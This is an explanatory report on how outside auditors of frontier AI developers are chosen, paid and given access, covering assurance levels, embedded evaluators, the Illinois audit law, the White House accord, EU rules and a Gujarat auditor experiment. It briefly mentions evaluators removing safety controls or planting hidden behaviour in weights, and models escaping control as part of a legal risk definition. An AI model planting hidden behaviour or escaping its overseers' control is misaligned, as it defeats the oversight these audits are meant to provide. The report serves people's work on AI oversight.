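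|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
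| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

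Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain, and they based their dates for the two highest levels on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of audits and an interest in the demand for them.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it tested a system through an API for three weeks and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This would be useful, because a model that readily wrote working attack code would probably have failed the tests. But someone better at prompting might still get such help from the model, and the company could have a more dangerous model that it didn't mention.

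An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and compares its written policies with its records and what staff say in interviews. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting. The auditor also uses statistical signatures of the models' behaviour to check that the company deploys the same models it submitted for the audit. Tests by Cai and colleagues showed that comparing only the models' text outputs can easily miss a quantised copy, so how well this check works depends on what else the auditor can see. The auditor would probably miss a training run that the company hid.

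AAL-3 relies on compute accounting, tracking how a company uses its processors, to find hidden training runs. If the processors could have done 100 units of work in a year and the auditor can account for 95, a hidden run can't have used more than 5. The calculation fails if the company has processors the auditor doesn't know about or has tampered with the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

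AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. It assumes that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day help the United States and China verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Several independent teams would inspect sites without notice and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Everyone would still have to trust well-studied cryptography, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that this trust could be misplaced.

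The higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the company as a whole. For example, a developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and an internal version of the same model with fewer safeguards and more permissions. It may also guard its public API but leave the stored weights exposed, and a thief who took the weights could run the model without the API's protections.

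METR's pilot doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It covered unreleased models and each company's internal monitoring, which goes beyond AAL-1, but its window was only a month. Its withdrawal rules were also much more lenient than those Brundage and colleagues propose. They want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. In the pilot, a company could withdraw without readers knowing it had taken part.

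Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier AI to meet at least AAL-1 for now, and the companies with the most advanced models to aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Even at AAL-2, the public would still have to assume that the companies weren't lying to their auditors.

### What the provider could lose

Developers have reasons to withhold access even if they have nothing to hide. Hurel and colleagues set out these reasons in the Access–Risk Matrix of their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project.

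The matrix rates most combinations of type of access and type of security risk as high, medium or low. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, while queries and evaluation results carry the least. The table pairs some of the risks they list with safeguards they recommend.

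| What the evaluator can do | What could go wrong | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Someone trains a copy on its answers or finds ways around its safety controls | Limits on queries, review of query patterns, a contractual ban on collecting answers for copying |
| Read weights and activations | Someone steals the model or its design | Enclaves, systems that block exports, staff screening |
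| Change the weights | Someone removes safety controls or plants hidden behaviour | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment |
| See training data and methods | A rival learns how to build a similar model | Access only to what the evaluator needs, data with added noise |
| Use the company's infrastructure | Someone steals login details or keeps access after the evaluation | Hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically |

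Hurel and colleagues recommend separate safeguards for seven risks but none for model manipulation, the main danger of the access they consider riskiest. They mention isolated fine-tuning only as a defence against people bypassing a model's safety controls. A simple precaution would be to let evaluators change only a temporary copy of the model and delete it afterwards, so that no tampering could reach customers.

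They describe their ratings as indicative, and many of their examples didn't involve evaluators. The closest real case is Meta's distribution of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is a good argument against giving outsiders a copy of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting them run tests on the company's own machines, where they could use the weights without downloading them.

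Charnock and colleagues also think that leaks are unlikely and that companies can manage the risk with methods from other industries. But they point out that safeguards take staff time and that a company may have few people who can set them up. Some tests also require a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual refusals, so a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack.

Some safeguards also conflict with evaluators' need to keep their tests private. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log and review evaluators' sessions to prevent theft. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work where the company can't observe their tests, so that it can't prepare for them next time. The double-blind trial with Gemini kept AVERI's prompts from Google, but AVERI couldn't examine the weights. An evaluator who wants to study a model's internals in secret would need a more elaborate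 enclave or a developer willing to accept less oversight of the evaluator's work.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing evaluators inside the companies so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this access would be permanent.

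Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes what the company hopes to gain from embedded evaluators, who can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to employees. They could notice a worrying result months earlier than evaluators who get a week of API access just before a release, and they could ask the person who ran the test about it. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

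In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, another outside evaluator. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR's team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

Chiodo, whom Krywko interviewed, agrees that auditors need to talk to people. He argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. But he thinks evaluators who have desks at the company and join its staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

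Anthropic's conditions for independence address only part of this objection. The company wants evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Those rules can stop an evaluator from profiting from a favourable report, but they do little about friendships with its staff. Rotating the evaluators, or having colleagues outside the company review their conclusions, might help more.

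Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Six evaluators could not cover every role at a company like Anthropic, so they would have to choose which roles to audit.

The critics also object to Anthropic reserving the right, in Amodei's essay, to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei had addressed part of this criticism by writing that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards remains wary, because she expects politics and commercial interests to decide what gets redacted.

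Amodei's rule protects findings better than it protects the evidence for them. Much of the best evidence about a company's progress is proprietary, so a company could follow the rule fully and still leave readers with a conclusion they can't check.

Something close to this happened on 5 November, when METR published two reports based on extensive non-public information from Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in Amodei's essay. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

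METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warns that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. The redactions matter more than usual because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

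Unwelcome news still reached the public despite the redactions. On the same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding came from an outside group, apparently METR, and was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

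The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checked Anthropic's August assessment of its models. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had worked with Anthropic on several reviews over the previous year, so its public disagreement is some evidence against capture. It is weaker evidence about the effects of embedding evaluators in a company, because METR's team had employee-like access for only a few weeks.

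## Audits set by law or agreement, and who chooses and pays the auditor

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers could see. A law can require an audit and specify who conducts it, what the auditor may see and who gets the full report. Illinois's new law specifies some of this, and a White House agreement with six AI companies specifies much less.

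### Whom the Illinois law covers

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which made Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the House had passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires audits only of a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The calculations include later fine-tuning and other changes to the model. A developer that built an equally capable model with fewer calculations could fall outside the law, because the threshold measures computing rather than ability.

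The definition also depends on who trained the model, not who runs it. When AWS serves Claude through Bedrock, AWS controls what customers get, but any duty to have the model audited falls on Anthropic. Anthropic can't access the AWS accounts where the model runs, so its auditor probably couldn't either.

This law would not help the hospital that wants to buy a pneumonia classifier. It mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. To count, the incident must also involve a model that gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

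### What the yearly audit tests

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The same section requires a report with each new model and regular summaries to the state about internal use, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

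Each year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with that section. A company that becomes a large developer after the Act's start date has 90 days to comply. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to the section on frameworks, and the wording of the Act supports this narrower reading. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor would check how the company's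 framework deals with incidents, but wouldn't have to check whether the company reported them on time.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, meaning its arrangements for making sure staff follow the rules. The Act doesn't define these controls further, but Latham & Watkins suggest they could include a named executive in charge of AI safety, board oversight, and written procedures for passing serious problems up to senior staff.

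The result of an audit depends largely on what the company has promised. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outside specialists will test every model before release to see whether it can help someone make biological weapons, while another promises only to consider outside tests where appropriate. The first developer would break its framework by skipping one test, but the second could skip them all. An auditor might object that the second framework is too vague to describe an approach, as the Act requires, but the Act sets no minimum amount of testing. A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise less.

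The same problem affects model substitution. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a change is substantial. If the framework doesn't count quantisation as a substantial change, the developer could serve a quantised copy without a new report. The auditor could confirm that the developer had followed its framework without learning which model customers get.

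### Whether the auditor can test the model

The Act gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. It doesn't mention weights, API access or tests of a model. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and these restrictions suit documents better than software. DLA Piper calls the law the first to require third-party audits "of AI models", which suggests more than the Act contains.

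An auditor could still argue for access to the model. If a developer published a summary stating that its model gave no useful help with biological weapons, the auditor might need to repeat some of the tests to know whether the summary was misleading. The developer could reply that its test records are enough. The Act would support that reply, because its ban on misleading statements doesn't apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Records may show what the developer reasonably believed, even if that belief was wrong.

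The law therefore guarantees an audit of documents and internal controls, and an auditor who wants to run the model may have to negotiate with the company paying for the audit. A document audit can still be useful because records may show that the developer skipped a promised test or ignored a warning from its staff. But a developer could comply fully with a framework that failed to detect a dangerous ability, and a document audit would probably miss that failure.

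### Competence and independence in Illinois

The developer chooses its auditor, and the state doesn't license or approve the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, although there is little agreement yet on what these are for frontier model safety.

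Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The firm suggests that developers start looking early, and says cybersecurity auditors might be able to learn AI safety before 2028.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain how the auditor manages those conflicts. These rules would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares or earning a bonus for a favorable report. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services.

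The Act also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor who reports a violation, although the audit fee can't depend on the result. An auditor who wants to be hired again the next year therefore has a reason to describe a serious failure as a minor deviation, and the Act doesn't provide for anyone to repeat the audit.

### What the public and the state see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

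The Act gives the state no explicit right to the full report. The attorney general and the agency can ask for the report, but the Act specifies that they get it "with redactions", and DLA Piper read it the same way. The Act also exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests, but that exemption doesn't entitle the state to one.

The attorney general might still get an unredacted copy during an investigation or lawsuit, since the developer has to keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five more years. But officials would first need a reason to look. If the most damaging paragraph is redacted, they may depend on a whistleblower to tell them about it.

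A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes prohibited misleading statements risks a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers the share is much smaller. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four AI Assurance Levels costs $1 million or more. A first fine might therefore cost less than a thorough audit, though the bad publicity could matter more than the fine.

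California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have similar rules on frameworks and incident reports, but neither requires an audit. Latham & Watkins notes that both require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, which leaves the policy on using third parties to the developer.

A federal rule could replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets the state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if, among other conditions, it requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. A voluntary agreement doesn't seem to meet that condition.

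### The White House accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed such an agreement on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks each company for four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
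2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The last step could give the auditor some protection, because the auditor can then report to directors who don't run the company day to day. It won't help much if the managers whose work is audited still decide whether to renew the auditor's contract.

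The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies promised that by 31 December 2026 they would set up their internal teams and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

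The December wording changes the auditor's job. Assessing controls might mean reading a company's rules for its AI agents and checking whether staff follow them, but monitoring model safety would presumably also require watching or testing the models, which takes much more access and different expertise. The published commitments leave unclear which of these the companies have to pay for.

They also don't give the auditor a right to see weights, training records or unreleased models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Its board committee could meet in January before the auditor had found anything, especially since the minimum standards for controls aren't due until that month.

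The companies face no penalties for missing the dates, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that calls the accord "nonbinding", while Trump called it morally binding. Public deadlines still put some pressure on the companies, since journalists can ask on 1 January whom each one has hired. Journalists will find it harder to learn whether the auditor has enough access.

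Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Customers might then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. The accord does leave these points undefined, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them.

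Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly and develop standards together. The standards may be practical because the companies know their systems best, but the companies would be writing the rules that their own auditors apply.

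### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of some companies whose algorithms outsiders can't easily inspect. The requirement, in Article 37, applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits test whether a company meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates and handling users' complaints. They cover the whole service, including its recommendation systems, but don't certify a particular model.

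As in Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The European rules on independence are more detailed. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so for 12 months after it. An auditor can't do these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fees can't depend on the result.

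The auditor also gets broader access, since the company must provide all relevant data, open its premises and answer the auditor's questions. The company may remove confidential or sensitive material from the public version of the report, but it must send the complete version to the European Commission and the national regulator. Illinois could have adopted this rule without exposing trade secrets to the public.

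Companies published the first reports in late 2024, and several contained negative overall opinions. A negative conclusion on a single duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so readers have to look at the individual findings to tell a company with one faulty procedure from a company with many. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left out some of the most disputed questions.

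The negative opinions show that auditors will sometimes criticise a company that pays them, but not how many failures the auditors missed or described too mildly. To find that out, someone would have to repeat a sample of the audits independently and compare the results.

The Commission can investigate companies itself rather than rely on the audits. In December 2025, after one such investigation, it fined the social network X €120 million for breaches that included a deceptive "verified" badge and a deficient advertising archive. A company that expects the regulator to investigate has less to gain from a lenient auditor.

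### When the regulator tests the model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself when the information it has requested from a provider isn't enough to judge compliance. It can also investigate whether one of the most capable models poses a "systemic risk", particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

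The Commission may appoint experts to do the work, provided they have relevant expertise and are independent of AI providers. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, hundreds of times the limit for a first violation in Illinois.

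The wording about access is broad, but it doesn't settle whether the experts can test the weights, and source code without the weights can't show how a model will behave. The Commission could argue that "technical means" include running tests on the weights, but a provider might offer only an API. The experts would then face the usual problem that the provider controls which model answers them.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate models but doesn't require it to, so the AI Office might never evaluate a given model, whereas an Article 37 audit must happen every year. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start using its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. How much these evaluations achieve will depend on how many skilled people the Commission can recruit who don't also need work from the providers.

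| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can see | Who gets the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | "Reasonably necessary" materials | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Not specified | The company and a committee of its board |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | The platform | Relevant data and premises, with answers to questions | The platform, the Commission and the national regulator |
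| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | The model through an API or other technical means, including source code | The Commission |

In three of the four arrangements, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits. Supporters of this system argue that auditors will stay honest to protect their reputations, and that conflict-of-interest rules will deal with the worst temptations.

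### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this assumption in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of many factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the readings to the state regulator. The regulator already certified the auditors, which was a form of accreditation.

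The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half to use a new system and left the others with the usual one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they no longer depended on the factory for their money.
3. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
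4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gases. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors weren't just careless, because careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions.

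Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't choosing and paying them. This is strong evidence that the arrangement caused the difference, because it can't be explained by the new system having attracted more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less than those under the usual system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties from the regulator.

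The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Random assignment may have mattered most, or the auditors may have feared the repeat measurements. The fixed fee was also higher than the usual audit price, so auditors could afford to do the work properly. A government that copied only one of the changes might get a much smaller effect.

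### What carries over to AI

Of the problems in Gujarat, the conflict of interest applies most directly to AI audits. In Illinois, a developer will choose its auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to hire the same auditor again. If the auditor reports that the developer broke its framework, the developer may have to pay a fine. The Illinois rules on shares and fees wouldn't clearly have prevented the false reports in Gujarat, since a factory could reward an auditor just by hiring it again the next year.

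The size of the effect in Gujarat probably doesn't carry over to AI audits. Gujarat's auditors had many small clients and sent most of their reports to an overworked regulator. An AI auditor would have a few famous clients, and journalists and rival experts would read its published reports closely. A false report would be more likely to be exposed and would do more damage to the auditor's reputation. An evaluator can also criticise a company while hoping to keep working with it, as METR's disagreements with Anthropic show.

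On the other hand, having few clients can make an auditor more dependent on each one. Suppose an auditor has n clients that pay equal fees, that it will lose a client if it reports a violation, and that it will lose all its clients if anyone shows that it covered one up. Honesty then costs one fee. A cover-up has a probability p of costing all n fees, so honesty pays only if

p · n > 1.

A 3% chance of exposure would be enough to keep an auditor with 50 clients honest. For an auditor whose clients were the six signatories of the White House accord, the chance would have to be more than 17%, and for one with two clients, more than 50%. This exaggerates the temptation, because real auditors also care about the truth and their professional standing. Still, it suggests that a small, specialised auditor needs more outside checking than a large firm with many other clients.

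Many AI audits would be harder to check by repeating the measurements. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Two competent AI evaluators, however, might honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough. If a second team found a danger that the first had missed, it might just have thought of a better test.

But parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat than a pollution test. A factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can store the exact weights the auditor examined and publish a commitment to them. A second auditor could run the same questions on the same model months later. It could also check factual findings, such as whether the company finished a promised test before release. A regulator could therefore recheck a sample of these findings and leave the overall judgement about safety to the original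 auditor.

Random assignment is also less practical with so few qualified auditors. If only three firms can do the work and one has a conflict of interest, only two are left to draw from. A new auditor might need months to understand a company's systems, and each change of auditor would give more outsiders access to its secrets. Gujarat's factories had far fewer secrets to protect, and their auditors used standard methods.

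Finally, truthful reports reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them. An Illinois official who gets a redacted report may not know what to act on, and under the White House accord no regulator receives the report. Changing who pays the auditor would do little good if nobody with the power to act on the findings could read them.

### Other ways to choose, pay and oversee auditors

Brundage and colleagues would let AI companies continue to pay their auditors, but with more safeguards than Illinois requires. They call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods, unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without explanation, and more than one auditor at the higher assurance levels. These safeguards would make a conflict of interest easier to see and a cover-up harder, but they wouldn't remove the conflict, because the company would still decide who gets the next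 contract. Disclosure also works only if someone acts on it. If there are three qualified auditors and all of them disclose that they earn most of their income from AI companies, a customer learns about the problem but has no other auditor to turn to.

If a central fund paid the auditors, as in Gujarat, their pay wouldn't depend on the company choosing them. In Illinois, the Act already requires large developers to pay fees that cover the state's costs of administering it. The legislature could extend these fees to cover the audits and let the state agency appoint the auditors. Developers would bear the same cost but couldn't reward a favourable report with another contract.

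State officials might then choose badly because they favour the cheapest bidder, know too little to recognise a poor audit, or face political pressure to appoint someone sympathetic or hostile to the developer. As a compromise, the developer could be allowed to reject a candidate for a stated reason, such as work for a direct competitor, but not to choose the replacement. The accord's independent board committees could play a similar role if they, rather than managers, hired and dismissed the auditor.

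Licensing addresses auditors' competence more than who pays them. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", but AI developers would still hire them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing could also encourage honesty if the government checked auditors' work and revoked licences for false reports, because an auditor that misreported to please one client could lose all its clients.

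Private accreditation is developing faster. Desai mentions a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that the auditor repeats every three months. Frequent tests are useful because models change often. But Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and they still reported false readings.

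In US financial auditing, companies pay their auditors, but a separate board oversees the auditors' work. Congress created this board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies and can punish them for poor audits. Fees on those companies provide much of its money. A similar body for AI could inspect auditors' evidence without publishing it, so someone outside the company could see the redacted material.
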